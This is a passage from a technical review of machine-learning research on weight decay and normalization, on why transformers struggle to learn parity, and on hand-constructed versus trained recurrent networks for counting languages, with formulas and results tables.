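The last expression is the angle, in radians, by which W turns at each step. With a learning rate of 0.001, it is about 2.6 degrees for a decay of 1 and 0.26 degrees for a decay of 0.01. (Van Laarhoven's table has η/λ under the square root, but his formula for the weight length gives ηλ.) *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (2025) reports that under AdamW, too, the length settles at a value set by the learning rate and the decay, after which each update acts like a rotation.

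The experimental evidence comes mainly from image classifiers with batch normalization, which computes its mean and variance over a batch of examples. When Van Laarhoven reset the weights to length 1 after every update, the strength of weight decay had almost no effect on test error, except at very high values. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018), the effective learning rate of a network's first layer fell tenfold in 50 epochs without weight decay and stayed roughly constant with it. This difference explained nearly all of the benefit of weight decay.

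### Which weights this covers in a transformer

In a typical modern transformer, normalization comes before each attention layer, each MLP and the unembedding. Few of the transformer's matrices are scale-invariant by themselves.

| Weights | Scale-invariant? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, attention output and MLP output | Only if all of them scale together | They add to one stream, which is normalized before use |
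| Queries and keys | No, unless the network normalizes the queries and keys themselves | Their size controls how sharp attention is |
| Values and first MLP matrix | No | Their size controls how much the layer adds to the stream |
| Unembedding | No | Its size controls the logits |

The networks in the placement study have no normalization before the unembedding, so even scaling all the matrices in the first row together would change the logits. The effective learning rate may contribute to the placement results, but weight decay still penalizes large logits in all these networks.

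*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) compared one-layer attention models with and without layer normalization. With layer normalization, the total weight norm when the model generalized varied considerably with the amount of training data, but the norm of the unembedding was nearly constant. This fits the table, since the unembedding's size still affects the size of the logits directly.

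They also held the weight norm constant during training, which tests Manir and Rupa's proposal of a common norm for generalization. Without normalization, the models generalized at every norm tested, but took far longer at higher ones. At 0.85, 1 and 1.15 times the norm at which generalization normally occurs, the median times to generalize were 718, 6,608 and 73,966 steps. The norm therefore affects when the general solution appears, but no particular norm is required. With layer normalization, holding the unembedding's norm above its usual value delayed generalization by at most a factor of about two. The comparison is not exact, because the first experiment fixed the norm of the whole network and the second fixed only the unembedding's.

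Some newer transformers normalize queries and keys after computing them, which makes the query and key matrices scale-invariant. In *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers*, Li (2026) replaced ordinary weight decay in such a network with a decay that pushes matrices toward low rank, so they use fewer independent directions. On addition modulo 97, with 40% of the pairs used for training, the network passed 95% test accuracy within 3,000 steps, whereas it remained below 50% with ordinary decay. Li calls the work preliminary and says it needs results from several seeds. The new decay also acted on the value and MLP matrices, which are not scale-invariant, so the improvement may not come from the queries and keys.

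For matrices whose scale does matter, ordinary decay can itself lower rank. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (2024) reports that stronger decay lowers the rank of the products of attention matrices, and that a strength of 0.1, common in large models, has a noticeable effect. This extends the earlier calculation, in which decay on two weights in a row acts like a penalty on absolute values. For a product of two matrices, decay acts like a penalty on the product's singular values (how strongly it stretches each independent direction), which favors having few that are nonzero.

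### Removing normalization from a trained model

Normalization might help a network find a solution during training but not be needed afterward. Heimersheim (2024) tested this on the smallest GPT-2 language model in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*. He replaced the standard deviation in the formula with a constant, its average over a sample of text, which makes the operation linear. He then trained the model further on about 500 million tokens.

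Replacing every standard deviation at once broke the model irreparably, but replacing them one layer at a time worked. On text from the same source, the final model had a loss of 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a model that received similar further training with normalization intact. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, was 29.5%, compared with 30.0%. Heimersheim estimates that a loss increase of 0.05 is like shrinking the model from 117 million weights to 93 million.

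*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion weights. The first three columns of numbers are for OpenWebText, the text used for the further training. The last column is for The Pile, a more varied collection, excluding sequences with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Loss with normalization | Loss without | Increase | Increase on The Pile, filtered |
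|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

An increase of 0.067 means the model gives the correct next token about 6% less probability on average. Longer training did not close the gap.

The trained models therefore need very little of what normalization does, but only after their weights have adjusted to its absence. This adjustment includes making the vectors more similar in length. In GPT-2 Medium, the vector at the first position normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but without normalization it stayed between about 300 and 500, close to the lengths of the other vectors. Baroni and colleagues added a term to the loss to encourage this, but they saw the same change without it.

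These models also started from weights learned with normalization. Their success proves that a good solution without normalization exists, but not that training can find it from random weights. Baroni and colleagues expect training without normalization from the start to work only for small language models.

Removing normalization also made the models overconfident. The original GPT-2 Medium has a few neurons that affect all logits about equally and adjust the model's confidence through the final normalization. Disabling these neurons raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalization. GPT-2 XL without normalization also had such high losses on a few unusual sequences in the unfiltered Pile that its average loss there rose to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*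 (2026) describes a variant that removes the internal normalization but keeps the final one to control the scale of the logits. Its losses on all four sizes of GPT-2 are similar to those of the models with no normalization.

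## Parity: a solution that exists and is not learned

Layer normalization affects how fast a network learns, and it can also turn a barely detectable signal into a confident answer. This matters for parity, where a network has to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A person can solve it with one bit of memory, by starting at 0 and flipping the bit at every 1. Recurrent networks, which read a string one symbol at a time, learn parity easily, even for strings longer than those in training. A transformer processes all the symbols at once in a fixed number of layers, so it can't flip a bit as it goes.

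Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, worked out weights that let a two-layer transformer solve parity. They also trained transformers with the same number of layers and heads, but these did not learn parity.

### The hand-constructed network

To find the parity of a string with k ones, the network counts the ones, marks position k, and checks whether that position is odd or even. The bit at position k doesn't matter.

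A token called CLS comes before the string, at position 0, and the network produces its output there. Let n be the number of tokens including CLS, so a string of five bits has n = 6. The input vector at position i has one entry for each kind of token (0, 1 or CLS), an entry equal to i/n, and an entry that is +1 at even positions and −1 at odd ones.

In the first layer, the queries and keys are all zero, so attention is uniform and every token gets a share of 1/n. Averaging the entries for the token 1 gives k/n, and averaging the entries for CLS gives 1/n. Every position now has both numbers. The MLP uses three ReLU neurons to compute

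$$\frac{1}{n}\big[\text{ReLU}(k-i-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(k-i) + \text{ReLU}(k-i+1)\big],$$

which is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. One position before k, for example, the bracket is 0 − 2 + 2 = 0.

In the second layer, two heads at the CLS position read the mark. One has attention scores of c at odd positions and −c at even ones, where c is any positive constant, and the other has the reverse. The network subtracts the second head's result from the first's to get a score, s, which is positive if the mark is on an odd position and negative if it is on an even one. The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts s into the probability that the answer is "odd".

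For the string 10110, k = 3 and n = 6, so the MLP puts a mark of 1/6 at position 3. With c = 1, the first head gives this position 29.4% of its attention and the second head gives it 4.0%. The difference times 1/6 is 0.042, so the network correctly answers "odd", with a probability of 51.1%.

Chiang and Cholak implemented the network and found that it got every answer right on strings of up to 1,000 bits. They based it partly on a feedforward network that Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986. The 1986 network handles only strings of one fixed length, but gradient descent can learn such a solution to parity from random weights.

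### Correct answers with almost no confidence

When n is even, the score is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}.$$

One factor of 1/n comes from the mark, and the other comes from attention, which divides its weight among all n tokens. For odd n the formula is longer, but the score is about the same size. Since tanh c is below 1, the score is at most $2/n^2$ when n is even. At n = 10 this bound is 0.02, which gives the right answer a probability of 50.5%. At n = 100 it is 0.0002, and the probability is 50.005%.

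These answers count as correct, but their training loss is barely lower than that of guessing. Guessing has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and the hand-constructed network's is at best 0.986 bits at n = 10 and 0.99986 bits at n = 100. Larger output weights could raise the confidence at any one length, but no fixed setting works at every length. To reach a score of 5, or a probability of 99.3%, the weights would have to be 250 times larger at n = 10 and 25,000 times larger at n = 100.

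Hahn had proved in 2020 that this problem affects more than one construction. In the transformers his result covers, changing one symbol in an input of length n changes the output by at most an amount proportional to 1/n. Changing one symbol always reverses the correct answer for parity, so the outputs for "odd" and "even" must get closer together as strings get longer.

### Layer normalization as an amplifier

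Hahn's result assumes that small changes in a network's activations cause only proportionally small changes in what follows. Layer normalization breaks this assumption when ε, the constant in its denominator, is zero. Chiang and Cholak exploit this by adding a layer that puts the score and its negative into an otherwise empty vector with d entries, (s, −s, 0, …, 0). This vector has mean 0 and variance $2s^2/d$, so normalization gives

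$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{2s^2/d}} = \pm\sqrt{d/2}$$

in the first entry. The size of s cancels and only its sign remains. Their normalized network has 18 entries per vector, because it stores every value together with its negative so that the mean is always zero. The score therefore becomes 3 or −3 at any length, and a larger output weight can then make the loss as small as desired.

A positive ε limits the amplification. At ε = 0.00001, a common setting, normalization can magnify the score by at most a factor of about 316. The table illustrates this by applying only the final normalization to the largest scores the formula allows. The full network also normalizes in earlier layers, which changes the exact numbers.

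| n | Score without normalization | Score with ε = 0 | Score with ε = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 (50.5%) | 3 (95.3%) | 2.71 (93.8%) |
| 100 | 0.0002 (50.005%) | 3 (95.3%) | 0.063 (51.6%) |
| 1,000 | 0.000002 (50.00005%) | 3 (95.3%) | 0.00063 (50.02%) |

Tests of the full network followed this pattern. The loss didn't depend on string length when ε was zero. With a positive ε, it was lower than without normalization but still rose toward 1 bit as the strings got longer. All the implementations Chiang and Cholak know of use a positive ε.

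Normalization also magnifies errors along with the score. At n = 100, an error of 0.0003 in the wrong direction is enough to reverse the sign of s. With ε = 0, the network would then give the wrong answer with full confidence.

### Attempts to train it

Chiang and Cholak trained transformers with the same position encodings as the construction, including the entry i/n, which favors the hand-written solution. The vectors had 16 entries, while the construction uses 9 without normalization and 18 with it. The MLPs had 64 neurons, compared with three in the construction. Chiang and Cholak used Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003 and set ε to 0.00001. The transformers did not learn parity with these settings or with many others.

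To see why the solution is hard to find, they started from the constructed network with ε = 0 and varied only the weight used to compute k/n. At its correct value of 1, the loss is almost zero and accuracy is perfect. On either side of 1, the loss oscillates rapidly.

The construction explains the oscillation. If a string has 50 ones and the weight is 1.02 instead of 1, the network marks position 51 and gets the wrong answer. At 1.04 it marks position 52, and the answer is right again. At 1.01 the mark is split equally between positions 50 and 51, and the score falls to zero. With 500 ones, an error of 0.1% in the weight is enough to make the score zero. Gradient descent that starts near 1 could easily settle on a different value.

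These experiments leave two possible reasons for the failure. When ε is zero, the constructed network scores well on the training objective, so training fails to reach it. But the training runs used a positive ε, which gives the constructed network a high loss on long strings unless its weights grow. Those runs may therefore also have failed because other solutions scored better on the objective.

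The weak influence of individual symbols can't fully explain why transformers don't learn parity. Chiang and Cholak also studied FIRST, the task of saying whether the first bit is 1. Hahn's limit applies here too, because one symbol determines the answer, yet transformers learn this task. However, transformers trained on strings of length 10 did hardly better than guessing at length 1,000, because their attention to the first position became diluted. Multiplying the attention scores by log n, where n is the string length, fixed this. A theory of why parity is hard to learn therefore has to explain why FIRST is not.

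### Sensitivity and sharpness

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) separates the two tasks by their average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of a given length.

| Function | Question | Average sensitivity for 3 bits | Growth with length n |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRST | Is the first bit 1? | 1 | None |
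| MAJORITY | Are more than half the bits 1? | 1.5 | In proportion to √n |
| PARITY | Is the number of 1s odd? | 3 | In proportion to n |

They prove that a transformer needs large weights or strong amplification to compute a highly sensitive function. Let B be the product, over all layers, of the largest factors by which layer normalization magnifies a vector (plus 1, for technical reasons). Let C be a measure of the size of the weights and embeddings, H the number of attention heads, and $\text{as}_n$ the average sensitivity at length n. Then

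$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[B^2] \;\ge\; \frac{\text{as}_n}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n},$$

where the average on the left is over all strings. For FIRST and MAJORITY, the right side doesn't grow with length. For parity it grows roughly as √n, so if the weights stay the same size, normalization has to magnify more and more.

This amplification makes the network fragile. Normalization magnifies differences strongly only when the entries of a vector are almost equal. Random changes to the weights make the entries differ more, so normalization no longer magnifies the small difference that encodes the answer.

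Hahn and Rofin measure the fragility by adding a random change of total size ρ to the weights and recording the average squared change in the output. This quantity, called sharpness, is written here as $S_{\rho,n}$. Their main theorem says that if the outputs are exactly 1 or −1 and the vectors are wide compared with the number of layers,

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\;\liminf_{n \to \infty}\; S_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\text{as}_n}{n} - \delta,$$

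where δ shrinks exponentially as the vectors get wider. For parity, $\text{as}_n/n$ is 1 at every length. A squared change of 1 is what would result if the altered network always gave 0, halfway between the two answers. So however small the change to the weights, a typical one ruins the network on long enough strings. For FIRST and MAJORITY, the bound is zero and rules nothing out.

The theorem limits length generalization. Training only approximates the exact parity solution, and even a network very close to that solution will fail once the strings are long enough.

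### Training on one length at a time

Hahn and Rofin tested the theory on transformers that each handled inputs of a single length, between 4 and 30 bits. They trained ten networks for each function and length, with learned position encodings and a squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. For parity, sharpness rose steadily with length. For FIRST, MAJORITY and MEAN (the average of the bits), it was orders of magnitude lower and barely increased.

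Some of these transformers did learn parity. At length 25, where there are about 33.6 million possible strings, 39 runs succeeded. But training hasn't found a single solution that works for all lengths. The researchers discarded unsuccessful runs before measuring sharpness, so the results don't measure how often training failed.

In the successful runs at length 25, sharpness jumped when the loss fell to zero, which is consistent with a steep, narrow minimum. Weight decay then shrank the weights, and amplification increased exponentially to compensate. In this setting, weight decay makes a network more dependent on normalization, although sharpness fell somewhat after its peak.

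In another experiment, Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random functions of ten bits, so several functions fit the training data. The transformers' outputs on the remaining inputs made the whole function less sensitive than the original, especially when there were few training examples. New networks trained on these completed functions also had lower sharpness than networks trained on the originals.

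The theorem describes the shape of the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. It explains failed training only if gradient descent also tends to avoid sharp minima, an assumption that has support but isn't a general law. Kövér and colleagues address a different part of the problem, showing that random starting weights almost never fall in the region that computes parity. The sharpness theorem also concerns the limit of very long strings and covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Language models normally use causal attention, in which each position attends only to itself and earlier ones.

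### Untrained networks favor simple functions

Networks tend to compute insensitive functions even before training. In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues examined the functions that networks with random weights compute. They evaluated each network on a grid of inputs, used Fourier frequencies and polynomial decompositions to measure how quickly its output varied, and also measured how well the output compressed. The measures largely agreed.

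Nearly all the MLPs with ReLU computed slowly varying functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. Width made no difference. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activation functions, the output varied much more when the network was deeper or its weights were larger. Residual connections pushed every type of network toward simple functions, and layer normalization removed most of the effect of weight size. Multiplying activations together, as attention does, made the functions more complex.

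The same seems to hold for transformers. An untrained GPT-2 produced fairly repetitive text, and replacing its activation function changed the amount of repetition much as it did in MLPs.

"Simple" here means that the output changes little when the input changes a little. By this measure, parity is as complex as a function of bits can be, even though a very short program computes it. A bias toward simple functions can therefore make a short algorithm harder to learn.

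Teney and colleagues found that the bias persists through training. They trained MLPs to add several whole numbers from 0 to 15 and classify the remainder after division by 10, 7 or 4. The smaller the divisor, the more often the answer switches as the sum increases. Parity is the extreme case, with a divisor of 2 and a switch at every step. ReLU networks could fit the training examples for all three divisors but generalized only for 10. Some networks with other activation functions solved all three versions, but only when the researchers tuned a factor multiplying each neuron's input. The best factor was larger for smaller divisors.

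Teney and colleagues also started training from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased toward simple ones, but training did not end at a complex solution. This suggests that the architecture matters and that a better starting point alone wouldn't be enough. They acknowledge that the result doesn't rule out a separate contribution from gradient descent.

### Learning a better activation function

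In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), Teney, Jiang and colleagues searched for activation functions suited to particular tasks. They represented each function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from fresh random weights with the function fixed, and an outer loop then adjusted the points to improve accuracy on examples not used in the inner loop.

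For image classification, the learned functions resembled the smooth GELU function when the search started from ReLU, and improved accuracy only slightly. On modular addition, they looked like waves, the networks learned about ten times faster than with ReLU, and the usual grokking delay almost vanished. This fits the rotation algorithm, since a network whose neurons already produce waves doesn't have to build them from ReLUs.

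A single activation function learned on all 22 algorithmic tasks scored 61.5% across them, compared with 19.9% for ReLU. The score combines speed and accuracy relative to the best result on each task, so it isn't the percentage of answers the networks got right. Some networks with learned functions lost accuracy on new examples when training continued, but the ReLU networks did not. Because the search for an activation function uses examples from the tasks themselves, the function may already contain part of the solution when the final training starts.

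The experiments used MLPs and did not include parity. A simple calculation suggests that a different activation function would solve only part of the problem for parity. A single neuron with a cosine activation could compute parity if every bit had a weight of π, because cos(πk) is 1 for even k and −1 for odd k. The neuron would give the answer with full confidence at any length, without normalization. But long strings would still require very precise weights. With 50 ones, weights 1% too large would make the output zero, and the same error erases the score in Chiang and Cholak's network.

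### Constructions without the awkward assumptions

Chiang and Cholak's network needs the entry i/n in its position encoding, so the encoding of every position changes with the string length n. In *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025) remove this requirement by adding a third layer. Their network doesn't use layer normalization, and its weights and position encoding don't depend on n.

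Their first layer recovers information about the length by averaging. If position i carries the number i f(i) − (i − 1) f(i − 1), the average over n positions is exactly f(n), for any chosen function f. The network uses this to obtain ln n at every position. In the second layer, each 0 gets only α/n times as much attention as each 1, where α is a small constant. The share of attention on the ones is then

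$$\gamma = \frac{1}{1 + \alpha/k - \alpha/n},$$

from which the network can work out k. It gives each position a number that is largest at position k, multiplies all these numbers by a large f(n), and uses them as attention scores in the third layer. Almost all attention then goes to position k, where the network reads off +1 or −1.

The answer is confident because f(n) is large. The proof uses α = 1/100, which makes the numbers at neighboring positions differ by only about a millionth when k is near 100, so f(n) has to be in the millions. Kozachinskiy and Steifer give no limit on how fast the position encoding grows.

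*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) constructs a four-layer transformer that computes parity. The network uses ordinary softmax attention and also works when positions can attend only to earlier ones. Its position encoding grows no faster than a fixed power of the position, but it includes the tenth power, which is already $10^{20}$ at position 100. Hahn and Rofin's theorem assumes position encodings of limited size, so it does not apply directly to this network. The solution may still be hard to reach, and the paper does not claim that training would find it.

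Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that one layer is not enough. With a single layer, each head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the input bits, and the average sensitivity of the final answer can grow only slightly faster than √n, while parity's sensitivity is n. Chiang and Cholak's two layers are therefore the minimum.

### Writing down the running parity

Transformers can learn parity far more easily if they write down intermediate results. For the string 10110, the parities of the first one, two, three, four and five bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Each step depends only on the previous parity and one new bit, however long the string is. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays bounded. In transformers they trained this way, sharpness stayed low even at lengths of around 300.

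Several results confirm that learning becomes easier:

- *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) trained transformers to find the parity of the first half of a string. With running parities, they learned it efficiently for up to 200 of 400 bits.
- *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to solve parity in steps. A transformer trained on a related task, which amounts to comparing the first and last symbols of a string, can also solve parity this way without further training.
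- *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a favorable bound on the error for parity of the full string with intermediate steps, and a much weaker guarantee without them.

Much of the help comes from the extra training signal. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study parity over a chosen subset of the bits. If the loss includes the correct intermediate parities and the model receives them at each step, one gradient update is enough to learn the task. The training data then already contain each step of the algorithm. They also prove that the model can learn efficiently when it generates the steps itself, but this requires additional data for checking that the steps are consistent.

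Intermediate steps don't automatically solve length generalization, since the model still has to find the next bit in a longer string. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) combines running parities with position coupling, which gives each bit and the parity computed up to it the same position number. The model can then look up the next bit by its position number instead of its distance.

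### Parity over a few bits

Parity over a few chosen bits is hard instead because the network has to discover which bits matter. Its sensitivity equals the number of relevant bits and doesn't grow with the string's length, so the sharpness theorem predicts no special difficulty. Kim and Suzuki prove that any gradient-based method with finite precision needs many iterations to find those bits without intermediate supervision, so the limit isn't specific to transformers.

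Changing the order or amount of training data can speed up the search. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports that transformers given 10,000 training steps failed to fit even the training examples when the dataset was large. Of the schedules tested, the best used a tenth of the data for the first 90% of training and all of it for the rest. Seeing fewer examples more often apparently helped the network find the relevant bits.

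*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) tested a gradual increase in difficulty on a one-layer transformer with a single head. The target was the parity of ten fixed input positions, and each of up to 20 phases let one more input bit vary. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect when the model used a growing number of intermediate steps, but with the same sequence of examples and no intermediate steps, it fell steadily as more of the relevant bits began to vary. At least in this small network, ordering the examples by difficulty did not replace the extra computation from intermediate steps.

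Without intermediate steps, longer strings remain a problem. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) compared families of counting, majority and parity tasks, with a parameter k setting the version of each task. On strings longer than those in training, accuracy on the majority tasks stayed above 96% for every k tested, while accuracy on parity fell from nearly perfect at k = 2 to 84.2% at k = 8. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) argues more generally that existing theories of what transformers can represent don't predict which tasks of this kind transformers will generalize on.

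## Matching counts: exact networks that training moves away from

Chiang and Cholak's parity experiments left open whether training failed to find the exact solution or other solutions had a lower loss. This is easier to check on a simpler task, recognizing strings of n a's followed by n b's, written $a^n b^n$. A person can write an exact solution by hand into the same small architecture that researchers train.

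The network reads a string one symbol at a time and gives probabilities for the next symbol, which can be a, b or an end marker. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) generated strings of a's followed by equally many b's, at each step adding another a and b with probability 70% or stopping with probability 30%. The best prediction after an a is therefore 70% a and 30% b. After the first b, the next symbol is certain to be b until the counts match, and then the end marker.

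### A counter with saturated gates

The architecture is an LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory vector c that it updates at every symbol:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

The products are entry by entry. The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1. f controls how much old memory to keep, i how much new information to add, and o how much of the memory to pass on. The new information g lies between −1 and 1. An output layer turns h into the three probabilities.

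The hand-constructed network has three memory entries. One is a counter, with g set to 1 for an a and −1 for a b. For aabb, it goes 1, 2, 1, 0. The other two entries stay at 1, and the output gate uses them to signal that the current symbol is an a or the start of the string. After a b, the gate passes on only the counter. If the counter is positive, the network predicts another b. If it is zero, all of h is zero, and the output layer's constant offsets predict the end.

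This works only if the gates f and i equal 1. A gate approaches 1 as its input grows but never reaches it, so Lan and colleagues give these gates an input of 127, at which the computer rounds the gate's value to exactly 1. If f were 0.999, the counter would end 0.02 below zero for n = 5, but about 5 below zero for n = 73. The network would then predict the end too early.

The hand-constructed network is correct for every n tested, from 1 to 1,500, and Lan and colleagues say it can be shown to be correct for any n.

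They also trained LSTMs of the same size with 3,360 combinations of settings, varying the amount of data, the starting weights, the penalties on the weights, dropout and early stopping, which ends training when the loss on held-out strings stops improving. The network with the lowest held-out loss had trained on 950 strings, none with n above 21. It handled every n up to 72, but at n = 73 it began accepting strings with one b too few. One of its memory entries worked as an imprecise counter that drifted slightly below zero.

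Its accuracy over all n up to 1,500 was 77.3%, but this number is hard to interpret because accuracy is measured on each symbol after the first b, and a network that always predicted b would score above 99%. The point at which the network first fails is more informative.

### Comparing the losses

To test whether the objective favors the exact network, Lan and colleagues compared its training loss with that of the trained networks. They also moved each network's weights along two random directions and evaluated a grid of 2,601 nearby networks. The table gives the lowest loss around each network. L1 penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and L2 the sum of their squares, both at a strength of 0.1.

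| Objective | Exact network | Best trained network | Best trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

The exact network is not a minimum of plain cross-entropy because the training strings are a random sample. No training string has more than 21 a's, so a network can lower its loss by predicting b with certainty after the 21st, where the exact network still gives b a probability of only 30%. The network trained without early stopping reached a slightly lower loss than the exact network.

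With L1 or L2 regularization, the exact network does far worse because some of its weights are very large. The squares of its published weights total about 404,000, almost all of it from 16 gate weights of 127 or 254. These weights are larger than they need to be, since in 32-bit arithmetic a gate already rounds to 1 at an input of 18. Replacing 127 with 18, and 254 with 36, would cut the total to about 9,200 and the L2 penalty to about 920, which is still more than 20 times the best trained network's penalty.

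However, these penalties are so strong that we can infer little about ordinary training from the comparison. A network with all weights at zero gives each symbol a probability of one third, for a loss of 1.10 and no penalty. This total is lower than that of every network in the L1 and L2 rows, so the minimum of either objective is not a network that counts well. With a weaker penalty, which would be a fairer test, the trained network would probably still have a lower penalized loss than this exact one, because their cross-entropies are nearly equal and the trained weights are much smaller. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive, and that a perfect network with a lower penalized loss could exist elsewhere.

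### Why a small weight can carry much information

Only description length ranks the exact network first. It is the number of bits needed to encode the model plus the number needed to encode the data. The data term is the cross-entropy summed over all symbols instead of averaged.

*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) converts each weight to a fraction and encodes its sign, numerator and denominator. A whole number with k binary digits takes 2k + 1 bits: k ones to give its length, a zero, and the digits themselves. The paper compares 1/10 with 0.02234. The table adds 127, the constant in the hand-constructed LSTM.

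| Weight | Fraction | Approximate code length | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 bits | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1,117/50,000 | 57 bits | 0.0005 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 bits | 16,129 |

The L2 penalty on a weight of 0.1 is about 20 times the penalty on 0.02234, although 0.1 has a much shorter code. In principle, a network could store a whole set of training strings in the digits of one weight, and dividing that weight by a million would make its penalty negligible without removing the information. The constant 127 has a short code but a very large L2 penalty, because the penalty grows with the square of the weight.

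How far this objection to L2 goes depends on the precision of the weights. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, studies transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly and whose weights must be multiples of a fixed step δ. A small weight then can't hide a long string of digits, and every nonzero weight costs at least δ² under L2. Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Musat proves that, for increasingly complex functions, the smallest possible sum of squared weights approaches

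$$\delta^2\,\frac{K}{\log_2 K}.$$

So under these conditions a small norm does imply a short description. The logarithm appears because the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. The theorem is about the smallest norm any such network can have, which training need not reach. It also doesn't apply to a function as simple as matching two counts, because it holds only in the limit of high complexity.

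### Searching without a gradient

A weight's code length jumps as its fraction changes, so description length has no useful gradient. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021) therefore used a genetic search instead of gradient descent. The search started from 125,000 random networks and, over 25,000 generations, copied the better ones with small random changes to their weights, connections, units or activation functions.

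The search found a network for $a^n b^n$ with a single hidden unit that counts, using 500 training strings, so such a network can be reached from random starting points, at least by this search. The network is small enough to check by hand, and the researchers prove that its probabilities are correct for every n, with an error below one in a million. None of the standard recurrent networks they trained for comparison generalized perfectly.

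The search did not always succeed. For Dyck-2, the language of correctly nested strings with two kinds of bracket, the best network it found scored 148,497 bits, while a hand-constructed one scored 147,804. A lower score is better, so the failure here came from the search rather than the objective. The researchers suggest that the memory this task needs, a stack, may be useful only when complete, so that no series of gradual improvements leads to it.

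### Starting at exact networks

To avoid having to find a solution, Abudy and colleagues started with exact or nearly exact recurrent networks for six languages and tested whether training under different objectives would preserve them. The languages include Dyck-1 (which has one kind of bracket), nested addition formulas, and a fragment of English with sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep".

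A genetic search could change both the weights and the architecture in the first experiment, but only the weights in the second. The table gives the test gap, the percentage by which the selected network's code for the test strings is longer than the theoretical optimum. An asterisk means the network gave some correct symbol a probability of zero. This would make the loss infinite, so the researchers replaced the zero with $10^{-10}$.

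| Language | Description length, architecture search | L1, architecture search | L2, architecture search | Description length, fixed | L1, fixed | L2, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^n b^n$ | 0.1 | 0.2* | 11.4* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| $a^n b^n c^n$ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2* | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5* | 10.7* | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1* | 21.3* | 0.0 | 2.8* | 11.2* |
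| Addition formulas | −0.4 | 1.0* | 1.4* | 0.1 | 0.4* | 5.1* |
| English fragment | 2.0* | 12.6* | 21.0* | 0.8 | 12.7* | 39.3* |

When the architecture could change, L2 had a larger gap than description length in every language. For Dyck-1, the gap was 10.7% with L2 and 0.1% with description length. The cause is that L2 penalizes extra connections very little if their weights are small. The $a^n b^n$ network selected with L2 used such connections to fit chance patterns in the training sample. The sum of its squared weights fell from 15 to 2.9, while its description grew from 139 bits to 600.

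The same genetic search optimized all three objectives, so the search is unlikely to explain the differences between them. But the L2 gap depended heavily on whether the search could add connections. With a fixed architecture, the gap fell from 11.4% to 0.1% for $a^n b^n$ and from 10.7% to 1.2% for Dyck-1, though it remained large for Dyck-2 and the English fragment. Ordinary training also keeps the architecture fixed, so the first experiment exaggerates the harm L2 would do in ordinary training on the simplest languages.

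However, a network can have a small gap without being exact, because the test weights each string by its probability. The best trained LSTM failed from n = 73 on, and a string with n = 73 has a probability of about one in 500 billion. A network that failed only from there on could still have a gap of 0.0%.

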